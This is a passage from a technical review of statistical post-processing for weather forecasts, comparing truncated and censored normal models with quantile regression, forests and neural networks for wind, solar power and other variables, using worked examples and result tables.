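with F(1) = 1, where B is the distribution function of the beta.

As in the two-part model for rain, these probabilities can have their own formulas, such as logistic regressions on the ensemble mean. This helps if zeros have causes other than light wind, such as maintenance. But two logistic regressions, each with an intercept and a slope, add four coefficients, and a 40-day window may contain too little data to estimate them. For example, it may include no days with full output.

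### One turbine or a region?

For a single turbine with a known power curve, the inverse transformation with censoring is a good first choice because it uses the curve directly, while the other methods have to estimate its effect from data. If the curve is unknown, a doubly censored normal fitted to the power forecasts is simpler. Either way, the forecast must give a positive probability to exactly zero power.

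A large farm behaves much like a single turbine, because all its turbines are exposed to similar wind. Exact zeros are less common, since one turning turbine prevents them, but output can stay near capacity for hours, so the model should include the upper limit. For forecasts a few minutes ahead, the evidence is strongest for the logit-normal distribution.

A region's total wind power rarely reaches zero or full capacity, because calm in one place often coincides with wind in another. A normal distribution truncated at zero is then adequate, and the more urgent task is to keep up with changes in installed capacity. Dividing each day's forecasts and observations by that day's installed capacity would help.

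### Sunlight, rivers and visibility

Horat and colleagues chose censoring for solar irradiance, but note that several studies have truncated their forecasts at zero even though irradiance is zero at night. Mayer, Baran and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods*, also used a doubly censored normal distribution, for seven solar plants in Hungary.

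The shape of the distribution between the limits seems to matter less. *A two-step machine learning approach to statistical post-processing of weather forecasts* (2022) reports that censored normal and censored logistic distributions performed almost equally for irradiance. However, both are symmetric before censoring, which can be too restrictive around sunset. At the Californian plant, irradiance at 8 pm was usually zero but occasionally as high as 50 W/m². Horat and colleagues suspect that this skew caused one of their neural networks to fail at that hour.

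River levels have a lower and an upper limit but do not pile up at either, so a distribution truncated at both ends is suitable. *Statistical post-processing of hydrological forecasts using Bayesian model averaging* (2018) first applies a Box–Cox transformation, which replaces a level x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with log x if λ = 0. This makes the skewed distribution of levels closer to normal. The forecast for the transformed level is a mixture of normal distributions, each truncated at both ends.

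Visibility has an upper limit because of the way stations report it. According to *Statistical post-processing of visibility ensemble forecasts* (2023), most stations round down to fixed steps, which are 100 m wide at short distances and 5 km wide between 35 and 70 km. A report of 70 km therefore means 70 km or more, so the observation is censored. *Parametric model for post-processing visibility ensemble forecasts* (2023) uses a mixture of a gamma and a truncated normal distribution, both censored at the highest value that stations report. Because the steps are fixed, another approach is to treat the 84 possible reports as categories and forecast a probability for each.

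## Does it beat quantile regression and other methods that assume no distribution?

For wind speed forecasts fitted to two months of data, the truncated normal does slightly better than quantile regression at lead times of a few days and about equally well at longer ones. Methods that assume no distribution do better in the lowest percentiles, and also for solar and wind power when several years of data are available. Most of these methods forecast a set of quantiles directly, such as the 10% quantile, which is the wind speed that the observation should fall below on one day in ten.

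### The pinball loss

Fitting a quantile requires a score that is lowest, on average, when the forecast quantile is right. Let q be the forecast of the quantile at level τ, and y the observation. The pinball loss is

- τ(y − q) if y is at or above q
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

The truncated normal forecast for the calm morning has a 10% quantile of 0.61 m/s. An observation of 3 m/s gives a loss of 0.1 × 2.39 = 0.24 m/s. An observation of 0.2 m/s, though much closer to the quantile, gives a larger loss of 0.9 × 0.41 = 0.37 m/s.

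This asymmetry puts the minimum in the right place. Raising q slightly increases the loss at the rate 1 − τ if the observation is below q, and reduces it at the rate τ if the observation is above. If G is the true distribution function, the expected loss changes at the rate

(1 − τ)G(q) − τ[1 − G(q)] = G(q) − τ,

which is zero when the probability of falling below q is exactly τ.

As Mayer and colleagues note, the CRPS is twice the integral of the pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1. To see this, take the levels above F(y), where the forecast quantile x lies above the observation. Substituting τ = F(x) turns their share of the doubled integral into

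2 ∫ [1 − F(x)](x − y)f(x) dx, with x running from y to infinity,

where f is the forecast density. Integration by parts gives ∫ [1 − F(x)]² dx, which is the part of the CRPS above the observation. The levels below F(y) give the other part in the same way.

The ensemble of 1, 2 and 3 m/s from the first section confirms this. Its quantile is 1 m/s for levels up to 1/3, 2 m/s up to 2/3 and 3 m/s above that. For an observation of 4 m/s, the integral of the pinball loss is 3/18 + 6/18 + 5/18 = 14/18, and doubling it gives 14/9, as before.

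Fitting a truncated normal by minimum CRPS and fitting many quantiles by pinball loss therefore minimize nearly the same quantity. But two parameters determine all the quantiles of a truncated normal, whereas quantile regression can adjust each one separately.

The outer quantiles contribute little to the CRPS. For a calibrated normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the expected pinball loss is 0.40σ at the median but only 0.10σ at the 5% quantile. One method can therefore have much better outer quantiles than another but a worse CRPS.

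### Quantile regression and crossing quantiles

Linear quantile regression models each quantile as an intercept plus a weighted sum of predictors, with separate coefficients for each quantile. If the only predictor is the ensemble mean, 50 quantiles need 100 coefficients, compared with four for the truncated normal. Mayer and colleagues used all 51 sorted ensemble members as predictors for 51 quantiles, which requires 52 × 51 = 2,652 coefficients. Minimizing the pinball loss is a linear programming problem, so even large fits are practical.

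Kocsis and Baran use a more flexible version for wind speed. They forecast 50 quantiles, at levels 1/51 to 50/51. Each is the sum of a constant and three smooth curves, whose inputs are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the raw ensemble. A penalty on the coefficients keeps the curves from bending too sharply.

To avoid negative speeds, Kocsis and Baran fit the quantiles of log(y + 0.01) and then convert them back. This is valid because an increasing transformation maps each quantile to the same quantile of the transformed variable. But the logarithm makes an error of 0.1 m/s count about ten times as much near 1 m/s as near 10 m/s, so light winds affect the coefficients more than they would in a truncated normal fitted by ordinary CRPS.

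When quantile regression fits each quantile separately, the quantiles can cross. Suppose the 80% quantile is 1.5 + 1.0f̄ and the 90% quantile is 1.0 + 1.3f̄, where f̄ is the ensemble mean. At f̄ = 1 m/s, the 80% quantile is 2.5 m/s and the 90% quantile is 2.3 m/s, which is impossible because the 90% quantile cannot be lower than the 80% quantile. The quantiles of a truncated normal cannot cross, because they all come from one distribution function.

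Kocsis and Baran prevent crossing by adding constraints to the linear program. A simpler cure is to sort the quantiles after forecasting them, as Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles*, do. Sorting can never make the total pinball loss worse. For quantiles q₁, q₂, … at levels τ₁, τ₂, …, the total is

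Σ τᵢ(y − qᵢ) + Σ max(qᵢ − y, 0).

The second sum is the same however we assign the quantiles to the levels, and the first is smallest when the highest quantile goes with the highest level. In the example, sorting reduces the total loss from 0.11 to 0.09 for an observation of 2.4 m/s. Frequent crossing is still a warning that the model has too many coefficients for the data.

### Forests, polynomials and adjusted ensembles

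A quantile regression forest forecasts from past cases that resemble the present one. Each decision tree in the forest repeatedly splits the past cases in two, for example by whether the ensemble mean exceeds 6 m/s, until the groups are small. Each split makes the observed winds within the two resulting groups as alike as possible. The same splits place a new forecast in one of the final groups, and the winds observed in that group form the tree's predictive distribution. The forest averages the distributions from hundreds of trees, each grown from a random sample of the cases and with a random choice of predictors at each split.

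A quantile regression forest cannot predict winds stronger than the strongest in its training data. A truncated normal distribution can, although its light tail can give them too little probability. *Statistical post-processing of wind speed forecasts using convolutional neural networks*, by Veldkamp, Whan and colleagues (2020), suggests fitting the forest to the errors of a linear regression instead. If the regression predicts 20 m/s and past errors reached 6 m/s, the forecast can extend to 26 m/s, even if the strongest wind in the training data was 22 m/s.

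A Bernstein quantile network forecasts the whole quantile function as a polynomial,

Q(τ) = Σ αₗ × C(d, l) τˡ(1 − τ)ᵈ⁻ˡ, with l running from 0 to d,

where C(d, l) is the number of ways to choose l items from d. A neural network computes the coefficients α₀, …, α_d from the predictors. If they are nonnegative and never decrease, the quantiles cannot be negative or cross. The network can guarantee both by computing α₀ and the steps between successive coefficients as positive numbers. Schulz and Lerch, in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, use degree 12, so each forecast has 13 coefficients. Its upper limit is α₁₂, which changes with the weather and can exceed the highest past observation.

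Member-by-member correction keeps the ensemble and moves its members. In the basic version that Schulz and Lerch describe, member xᵢ becomes

a + bx̄ + (c + d/δ)(xᵢ − x̄),

where x̄ is the ensemble mean and δ is the mean absolute difference between members. The first two terms correct the centre. The last one changes the spread, so that the mean difference becomes cδ + d. For members of 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s, δ is 1.25 m/s. With a = −0.5, b = 1, c = 1.2 and d = 0.5, the corrected members are −0.4, 1.2, 2.8 and 4.4 m/s. The formula does not prevent negative speeds, which is a clear disadvantage in light wind.

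Its main advantage is that each member remains a coherent weather scenario. If a front arrives early in one member, the corrected values still reflect that at every station and hour. Fitting a truncated normal to each station and hour separately loses the links between them, and restoring those links takes an additional step.

Isotonic distributional regression assumes only that strong wind is at least as likely after a higher forecast as after a lower one. Suppose five past forecasts were 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 m/s, and the wind exceeded 5 m/s only after the forecasts of 3 and 6. The frequencies 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 violate this assumption, so the method averages the middle three and obtains probabilities of 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. Repeating this for every threshold gives a full distribution for each forecast. The method needs no tuning, but its distributions assign probability only to wind speeds that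 occurred in the past data.

Conformal adjustment corrects the prediction intervals of another method. Bruninx and colleagues apply it to quantile regression as follows.

1. Set aside some past cases that the quantile model has not used.
2. For each one, compute max(q_low − y, y − q_high), where q_low and q_high are the ends of the forecast interval. This is positive if the observation fell outside the interval and negative if it fell inside.
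3. For a 90% interval and 99 such cases, take the 90th smallest value.
4. Widen every new interval by that amount at both ends, or narrow it if the value is negative.

If the value is 0.4 m/s, an interval from 1 to 6 m/s becomes 0.6 to 6.4 m/s. With n cases, the coverage of a 90% interval is guaranteed to be at least 90% and at most 1/(n + 1) higher, provided new cases follow the same distribution as the old ones. The guarantee applies to average coverage over all weather, so intervals can still be too narrow in storms and too wide in calm. It can also fail when the season or weather model changes. Because the procedure accepts any interval, forecasters could also apply it to intervals from a truncated normal.

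The methods differ greatly in how much data researchers have given them.

| Method | What the fit estimates | Training data in one test |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression with smooth curves | Separate curves for each quantile | 60 days from about 92 stations together |
| Quantile regression forest | Groups of similar past cases | About four years from one station |
| Bernstein quantile network | The weights of a neural network | About five years from 175 stations together |
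| Member-by-member correction | In its basic form, four coefficients | Three calendar months in each of five years from one station |
| Isotonic distributional regression | A distribution for each forecast, in increasing order | About five years from one station |
| Conformal adjustment | One margin for each interval | One year of hourly data from one wind farm |

### Wind speed with two months of data

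Kocsis and Baran (2026) ran the most recent test of the truncated normal against quantile regression. They used the 9,246 stations, 79 autumn days and two ECMWF ensembles from the first section, with rolling 60-day windows. To make the scores comparable, they reduced each truncated normal to 50 quantiles.

The truncated normal had the lower mean CRPS up to seven days ahead with both ensembles. The difference was statistically significant only on days 1 to 3 for the physics-based ensemble and days 1 to 4 for the machine-learned one. Both methods were significantly better than climatology up to day 11.

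Quantile regression was better calibrated than the truncated normal, with flatter rank histograms and 96% intervals whose coverage was closer to the target. Its pinball loss was significantly lower at the 5% quantile at every lead time, and generally lower at the 10% quantile too. The truncated normal tended to do better from the 25% quantile upwards at short lead times. After day 7, however, its loss at the 95% quantile was significantly higher than that of quantile regression, and the gap grew with lead time.

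These results are compatible because the middle quantiles count most in the CRPS. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on which quantiles the user needs. Quantile regression would probably be better for a sailing club that wants to know the chance of too little wind.

Calm reports may partly explain why the truncated normal does poorly at the 5% quantile. If a station records exactly zero on 10% of mornings like the calm one, the correct 5% quantile is zero, but the truncated normal gives 0.32 m/s. Quantile regression can put several quantiles almost at zero. Its fit also uses a logarithm, which favours accuracy in light wind. Kocsis and Baran did not test either explanation.

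The CRPS comparison is seriously confounded, because Kocsis and Baran fitted the truncated normal to 60 cases from each station but quantile regression to about 5,500 cases from each of 100 clusters. They suggest that this difference could explain the truncated normal's lead.

A station behind a ridge, for example, may have a bias that the other stations in its cluster do not share. Such biases should matter most in the first few days of the forecast, when the ensemble is otherwise accurate, which is when the truncated normal performed better.

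However, pooling does not always make forecasts worse. In Lerch and Baran's European test, clustering stations slightly improved the truncated normal's forecasts. Those clusters were smaller and covered one continent, so their stations were probably more alike.

### Wind with several years of data

Ten years earlier, quantile regression forests had already done better than a version of the truncated normal. In *Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts Using Quantile Regression Forests and Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, Taillardat, Mestre and colleagues (2016) used the French weather service's 35-member ensemble at 87 stations from 2011 to 2014. For EMOS, they used a truncated normal for the square root of wind speed, which performed best of the distributions they tried. One forest used only the month and statistics of the wind forecasts, while the other had more than 40 predictors, including other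 weather variables. The table gives the CRPS in m/s at two airports for forecasts 24 hours ahead.

| Forecast | Lyon | Paris-Orly |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.858 | 0.739 |
| Truncated normal for the square root | 0.765 | 0.630 |
| Forest, wind forecasts and month only | 0.759 | 0.656 |
| Forest, more than 40 predictors | 0.735 | 0.613 |

At these airports, the forest clearly beat EMOS only when it had the extra predictors. But Taillardat and colleagues report that, over all stations and lead times, the forest had a much better CRPS than EMOS even without those predictors.

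The forests also had more training data. For each test month, they were trained on all the other months of the four years, including later ones, while EMOS was trained on the preceding year. Taillardat and colleagues chose that year-long window because it gave EMOS its best results, but the test still cannot separate the benefit of assuming no distribution from the benefit of more data.

Too many observations fell below the lowest quantile of the EMOS forecasts, a fault similar to the one in the 2026 study. Taillardat and colleagues suspected that the distribution was unsuitable for light wind.

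The 2021 gust study compared more methods on the same data. Schulz and Lerch trained them on German forecasts from December 2010 to 2015 and tested them on forecasts from 2016, at 175 stations and up to 21 hours ahead. They used a truncated logistic distribution in their EMOS model after finding only small differences between it and a truncated normal.

| Method | Predictors | Mean CRPS (m/s) | Coverage of the 90.5% interval |
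|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | | 1.33 | 47.9% |
| EMOS, truncated logistic | Gust ensemble | 0.95 | 92.5% |
| Member-by-member correction | Gust ensemble | 0.97 | 90.8% |
| Isotonic distributional regression | Gust ensemble | 0.98 | 84.0% |
| Quantile regression forest | Many weather variables | 0.87 | 91.4% |
| Bernstein quantile network | Many weather variables | 0.84 | 90.4% |

With the gust ensemble as the only predictor, the parametric model had the best CRPS. It was significantly better than member-by-member correction in 98% of the combinations of station and lead time, and better than isotonic regression in 83%.

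The small lead over member-by-member correction may partly reflect the number of members. Twenty random draws from a perfectly calibrated distribution have an expected CRPS 5% higher than that of the distribution itself, and the difference here was only 2%. Computing time was a clearer drawback of member-by-member correction, which took more than 35 days compared with 19 minutes for EMOS, mainly because Schulz and Lerch extended it to treat four groups of members separately.

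The forest and the Bernstein network were better still, but they also used other weather variables as predictors. A network that used similar information to set the two parameters of a truncated logistic distribution matched the Bernstein network's CRPS of 0.84 m/s. For these gusts, the extra predictors therefore mattered much more than being able to fit a distribution of any shape.

For very low gust thresholds, only the forest and isotonic regression, both based on past cases, gave better probabilities than climatology. But above 30 m/s, the forest was one of the two methods that lost the most skill, as expected since it cannot extrapolate.

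### Solar and wind power

For solar power, quantile methods did better than methods based on a normal distribution, even with the same ensemble as input. In 2025, Mayer and colleagues trained seven methods on four years of data from seven Hungarian solar plants and tested them on 2023. They forecast the following day in 15-minute steps, which gave about 70,000 daytime training cases per plant. The parametric methods used a normal distribution censored at zero and at full capacity.

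The scores in the table are percentages of mean daytime output. The reliability term is the part of the CRPS that comes from miscalibration, so lower is better.

| Method | CRPS | Reliability term |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 21.33% | 7.63% |
| Censored normal, EMOS | 18.95% | 1.66% |
| Censored normal, neural network | 18.58% | 1.97% |
| Linear quantile regression | 18.65% | 0.46% |
| Quantile regression network | 18.18% | 0.44% |
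| Bernstein quantile network | 18.19% | 0.83% |
| Non-crossing quantile network | 18.20% | 0.47% |

Linear quantile regression had a lower CRPS than censored normal EMOS at all seven plants, and one of the three quantile networks was the best method at each plant. The improvements over EMOS were modest, at 1.6% for linear quantile regression and 4.1% for the best network. EMOS had already achieved most of the improvement over the raw ensemble using a censored normal distribution.

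The CRPS also contains a resolution term, which rewards forecasts for distinguishing between situations with different outcomes. Compared with EMOS, linear quantile regression gained 1.20 percentage points in reliability and lost 0.90 in resolution, for a net gain of 0.30, as shown in the table.

The plots for one week in April suggest why the normal distribution was less reliable. When the ensemble predicted a clear morning, the censored normal gave narrow intervals, while those from the quantile methods extended much further towards low output. On a morning forecast to be clear, output can hardly exceed the forecast but can fall far below it if clouds appear. A normal distribution can represent this asymmetry only by cutting off its upper tail at capacity, which has little effect in the morning because output is usually well below capacity then.

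Allowing nonlinear relations improved the forecasts about as much as dropping the assumed distribution. With a censored normal, replacing the linear model with a neural network lowered the CRPS by 0.37 points. Replacing the censored normal with quantiles predicted without an assumed distribution lowered it by 0.30 points for linear models and 0.40 for networks. The 0.40 figure may be too high, because Mayer and colleagues ran 100 tuning trials for each quantile network at each plant but used a fixed design for the censored normal network.

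EMOS also used separate coefficients for each time of day, while the other methods pooled all times. This probably made little difference, since a boosted version of EMOS that pooled all times had almost the same CRPS (18.96%). Mayer and colleagues removed daytime records of zero output as probable faults, so the test is weak evidence of how well the methods forecast exact zeros.

Bruninx and colleagues found a similar ranking for wind power at all nine Belgian offshore wind farms. They trained on hourly data from 2021 to 2023, tested on data from 2024, and combined forecasts from five weather models instead of using one centre's ensemble. Three of their methods built on gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The first predicted the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, the second was quantile regression with conformal adjustment, and the third was a diffusion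 model, which learns to turn random noise into samples of possible power output. The table gives the CRPS as a percentage of capacity.

| Forecast wind | Normal distribution | Quantile regression with conformal adjustment | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the cut-in speed | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Between cut-in and rated speed | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Above the rated speed | 6.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
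| All conditions | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

Bruninx and colleagues omit the factor of two from their integral for the CRPS. Their scores seem to include it, however, because they are about 0.7 times the mean absolute errors, which is the ratio for a calibrated normal forecast.

On the steep part of the power curve, the normal distribution was only about 3% worse than quantile regression. Below the cut-in speed, its CRPS was twice as high, and it gave intervals that included negative power.

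Truncating the normal at zero would remove the negative values but could make the score worse. If the location is zero and the turbines produce nothing, the CRPS is 0.23σ for the ordinary normal, 0.47σ for the truncated one and 0.12σ for the censored one. Refitting would reduce σ and narrow the gap. Bruninx and colleagues did not test a truncated or censored normal, so their results show the harm from ignoring the limits altogether. They also fitted their normal model by minimizing the logarithmic score, which can make forecasts too wide if the distribution is wrong.

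The diffusion model had the best average score but needed careful tuning. With its default settings, its CRPS was 1.8% on the training data and 6.0% on the test data, which clearly indicates overfitting. Conformal adjustment did not make the quantile forecasts equally reliable everywhere. All the methods were harder to calibrate below the cut-in speed and above the rated speed than in between.

### Why do the rankings differ?

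Sample size matters because assuming a shape for the distribution makes the estimates more precise but can also make them wrong. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, and we want their 5% quantile. With 60 cases, only about three errors fall below it, and an estimate read from the sorted errors has a standard error of about 0.55 m/s. Computing the quantile from the estimated mean and standard deviation uses all 60 errors and reduces the standard error to about 0.40 m/s.

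Suppose the true shape differs a little from the normal, so that the normal formula is off by 0.2 m/s no matter how much data we have. The distribution-free estimate then becomes more accurate after about 210 independent cases. A 60-day window at one station provides well under that number, while four years of solar data provide far more, even though neighbouring quarter-hours are not independent. Mayer and colleagues likewise expect parametric methods to perform best when data are scarce.

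Extra predictors explain much of the success of forests and networks in the gust study, but not the results for power, because the solar methods all used the same power ensemble and the Belgian methods all used the same weather forecasts.

For power, the most likely explanation is the shape of the outcome's distribution. Solar output on a clear morning is strongly skewed, and turbine output is often zero or at capacity. Wind speed is closer to a truncated normal, except near zero and in the upper tail. Those exceptions are consistent with the 2026 results, in which quantile regression did best at the 5% quantile and, at long lead times, at the 95% quantile.

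It is still uncertain how much the assumed shape of the distribution affects wind speed forecasts, because none of these studies compared the truncated normal and quantile regression using the same stations, days and predictors. A simple test with Kocsis and Baran's data would be to fit the truncated normal to the same 100 clusters, which would show how much of its early lead came from the distribution and how much from fitting each station separately.

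## Can a neural network set the parameters better than a linear rule?

A neural network helps mainly when it has more inputs than the ensemble's mean and spread. With only those two inputs, a simple network has improved the CRPS of truncated normal wind forecasts by about 1% or not at all. With many predictors and several years of data, networks do well at stations included in the training data. But at German stations left out of the training, linear rules with selected predictors did better than networks.

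### From link functions to a network

A distributional regression network keeps the predictive distribution but replaces the link functions with a neural network. Rasp and Lerch (2018) introduced the method for temperature, using a normal distribution, in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*. For wind speed, the network outputs the location and scale of a truncated normal, and training minimizes the same closed-form CRPS as before.

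The network has at least one hidden layer of nodes between the inputs and the two outputs. Each node computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total z, often max(0, z). The outputs are weighted sums of the nodes' results.

A linear rule has the same slope everywhere, but each extra node in a neural network can add a bend. Suppose one node computes max(0, f̄) and another max(0, f̄ − 8), where f̄ is the ensemble mean in m/s. If the location is the first result minus 0.3 times the second, it equals the ensemble mean up to 8 m/s and then rises by only 0.7 m/s for each further 1 m/s. An ensemble mean of 12 m/s then gives a location of 10.8 m/s.

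The scale must be positive, but the output layer's weighted sum, θ, can be negative. The network therefore transforms θ, usually with exp(θ) or with softplus, log(1 + exp(θ)). The calm morning's scale of 2 m/s corresponds to θ = 0.69 with the exponential and θ = 1.85 with softplus. Softplus is less sensitive to large values of θ, and raising θ by 1 in this example increases the scale to only 2.9 m/s, compared with 5.4 m/s for the exponential.

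Schulz and Lerch, in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, also apply softplus to the location, which makes it positive. The truncated density divides by the untruncated normal's probability of exceeding zero, and training becomes unstable when that probability is tiny. A positive location keeps it at one half or more. They noticed no loss of accuracy, and the restriction rules out the large negative locations that can ruin a linear fit.

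Training starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the CRPS. It often stops when the score on data set aside for this purpose no longer improves. Because different random starts give different networks, Rasp and Lerch train ten and average the distribution parameters they output, as do Schulz and Lerch.

### Extra predictors and boosting

Adding a predictor such as cloud cover to a network takes one more input and one more weight for each node in the first hidden layer. The network can also learn a few numbers for each station, called a station embedding, and use them as inputs. One network can then correct the forecasts for all stations while adjusting the correction to each station.

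A neural network needs more training data than a linear rule because it has more weights to estimate. The Hungarian network described below, with three inputs and 25 hidden nodes, has 152 weights, compared with five coefficients in the linear rule. Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, consider this need for more data the method's largest disadvantage.

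Boosting is a middle course, which Messner, Mayr and Zeileis proposed for EMOS in 2017. It keeps linear formulas but lets the data choose the predictors x₁, …, x_p:

μ = a + b₁x₁ + … + b_px_p and log σ = c + d₁x₁ + … + d_px_p.

The procedure is as follows.

1. Set all coefficients to zero.
2. For each training case, compute how the score would change if μ or σ changed slightly.
3. Find the predictor most strongly correlated with these changes, and move its coefficient a small step in the direction that improves the score.
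4. Repeat the last two steps, and stop before the model starts to fit noise.

Boosting leaves the coefficient of any predictor it never picks at zero, so it can search through dozens of predictors without using them all. But it cannot make the effect of one predictor depend on another. For example, if the ensemble forecasts too much wind in a valley only on clear nights, a boosted rule needs someone to supply "clear and night" as a predictor, while a network can learn the combination.

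### Nonlinearity, predictors or pooled data?

Neural networks can represent nonlinear relationships and interactions between predictors. They are often also given more predictors than the linear rules they are compared with, and trained on many stations together. A better score alone does not show which of these differences helped.

Rasp and Lerch separated them most clearly, though they studied temperature. They trained models on 48-hour forecasts for German stations from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on forecasts from 2016. The table gives the mean CRPS in °C for networks with a hidden layer and for networks without one, which are linear rules.

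| Inputs | No hidden layer | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread of the temperature ensemble | 1.01 | No improvement |
| The same, with a station embedding | 0.91 | No improvement |
| The same, with other weather variables and station altitude and position | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| All of these | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Nonlinearity improved the CRPS by 5–10%, but only when the network had other predictors to combine. Pooling the stations gave no gain by itself. Linear rules fitted separately to each station had a CRPS of 0.90, about the same as the pooled linear network with an embedding. A boosted linear rule for each station reached 0.80, close to the best network.

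The length of the training record mattered too. With one year of data, the best network scored 0.82 and the boosted rule 0.85. Eight more years of data barely improved the plain linear rules.

In Schulz and Lerch's 2021 wind gust study, the ordinary linear rule had a CRPS of 0.95 m/s, the boosted rule 0.88, and the network with the same distribution 0.84. The boosted rule therefore achieved nearly two thirds of the network's gain over the ordinary rule while still using linear links. The rest could come from nonlinearity or from pooling, since Schulz and Lerch fitted the boosted rule separately to each station and the network to all 175 stations together.

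The gust network hardly used the gust ensemble's spread. Randomly shuffling the spread values among forecasts barely changed its score, so it must have set the scale mainly from other inputs.

### Three Hungarian wind farms

In 2021, Baran and Baran tested a network that sets the parameters of the truncated normal itself, without adding other weather variables. They forecast the 100 m wind in 15-minute steps up to 48 hours ahead. They trained both the network and the linear rule on the previous 51 days and tested them over 273 days from June 2020 to March 2021.

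The network's inputs were the control run, the mean of the other ten members and the standard deviation of all eleven. The table shows how much each method improved the CRPS of the raw ensemble.

| Method | Improvement in CRPS |
|---|---|
| Truncated normal, network | 11.1% |
| Truncated normal, linear rule | 10.3% |
| Log-normal, linear rule | 9.5% |
| Truncated GEV, linear rule | 9.1% |

By these figures, the network's CRPS was 0.9% lower than the linear truncated normal's. At some lead times, particularly around 20 and 23 hours, the linear rule was slightly better.

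The two methods produced almost the same locations. The ensemble mean was only 0.14 m/s too high on average, so neither method had much to correct. The scales differed considerably, and Baran and Baran attribute the network's advantage to its more general model of the scale.

That explanation is plausible, but the test cannot separate it from the effect of pooling. The linear rule was fitted separately for each farm and each of the 192 lead times, so each fit had only 51 cases for five coefficients. One network covered all three farms and a whole day of lead times, which gave it about 14,700 cases. Cases from neighbouring quarter-hours are far from independent, but the network's estimate of the scale was probably still much less noisy than the linear rule's. Fitting a linear rule to the same pooled cases would show whether nonlinearity contributed anything.

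Pooling also had a drawback. The coverage of the network's prediction intervals varied with the time of day, whereas the coverage of the linear rules did not.

### German stations with and without observations

Forecasters also need corrected forecasts for places with no weather station, where they cannot fit a model to local observations. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, simulated this with 182 German stations, training models on 129 of them and using those models to forecast for the other 53 as well. The models corrected the 50-member ECMWF ensemble's forecasts of 10 m wind speed 48 hours ahead, and the test year was 2016.

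All models produced truncated normal forecasts. The linear rule had regional, clustered and local versions, which differed in how they set the coefficients for a station left out of training. The regional version used the same coefficients everywhere, the clustered version assigned the station to the cluster with the most similar recent forecasts, and the local version used the coefficients of the single most similar training station.

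Lakatos compared these rules with three networks. The distributional regression network treats each station separately. A graph network also averages information from stations within 50 km, and a transformer learns how much weight to give every other station. None of the networks needs an extra step for a station left out of training, because they require only that station's inputs.

The table gives the mean CRPS in m/s. "Many predictors" means 46 variables, including other weather forecasts and each station's position and altitude. The linear rules in those columns are boosted.

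| Method | Mean and spread, training stations | Mean and spread, left-out stations | Many predictors, training stations | Many predictors, left-out stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.986 | 0.966 | 0.986 | 0.966 |
| Regional linear rule | 0.865 | 0.841 | 0.806 | 0.769 |
| Clustered linear rule | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| Local linear rule | 0.625 | 1.074 | 0.595 | 1.204 |
| Distributional regression network | 0.855 | 0.841 | 0.604 | 0.827 |
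| Transformer | 0.867 | 0.856 | 0.574 | 0.840 |
| Graph network | 0.810 | 0.843 | 0.672 | 0.786 |

Lakatos reports that, with only the ensemble mean and spread as inputs, the local linear rule beat the distributional regression network by 26.8% at the training stations and lost to it by 27.1% at the others, though the rounded scores in the table imply a loss of 27.7%. The result at the training stations is weak evidence about whether linearity helps, because the network had no input that identified the station. It had to give a sheltered valley and an exposed ridge the same correction whenever their forecasts had the same mean and spread.

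The regional rule is the fairer comparison, because it has the same inputs as the network and also pools data from all stations. The network was 1.2% better than that rule at the training stations and no better at the stations left out of training. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because the network was trained on about nine years of data and the regional rule on 35 days.

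The borrowed local coefficients did worse than no correction. Their 96% intervals contained only 82% of the observations at left-out stations. The matching uses forecasts from a grid with points roughly 35 to 55 km apart, so two stations can have nearly identical forecasts but very different surroundings.

At the left-out stations, other rules could improve the uncertainty estimates much more than the single-number forecasts. The regional rule based on mean and spread lowered the CRPS by 13%, but the mean absolute error of its median by only 2.5%.

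With many predictors, the transformer performed best at the training stations, 3.5% better than the local boosted rule. At the stations left out of training, the clustered and regional boosted rules performed almost equally well, about 7% better than the distributional regression network.

The extra predictors improved that network by 29% at the training stations but by less than 2% at the left-out ones. This is probably because position and altitude identify each training station, so the network can learn a separate correction for each one that does not apply elsewhere. A linear rule is too simple to memorize 129 stations, though it can still learn that wind increases with altitude. With the extra predictors, the regional rule improved by 9% at the left-out stations.

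The ranking may depend on the variable and on which stations are left out of training. Lakatos reports results for one such split. In a similar test for temperature, the transformer and the distributional regression network were slightly better than the boosted rules at the left-out stations.

### What a better network cannot change

A network can set the location and scale to any values, but the distribution is still a truncated normal, which cannot give a positive probability to exactly zero, have two peaks, or have a heavier upper tail without also being wider elsewhere.

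For the port in the earlier example, a truncated normal with a forecast mean of 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 3 m/s gives a 0.04% chance of wind above 20 m/s, however those parameters were set. To match the log-normal's 0.61% with the same mean, the standard deviation would have to rise to about 3.9 m/s. But that would also raise the chance of wind above 15 m/s from 4.8% to about 10%, compared with the log-normal's 6.3%.

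Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, used a neural network to set the parameters of a truncated normal for wind speed at 124 British stations, three days ahead. They trained it 100 times from different random starts. The networks had almost the same CRPS and similar overall calibration, but above 12.5 m/s some were reasonably well calibrated and others were severely miscalibrated. Rare strong winds affect the CRPS so little that training can produce quite different scales for them.

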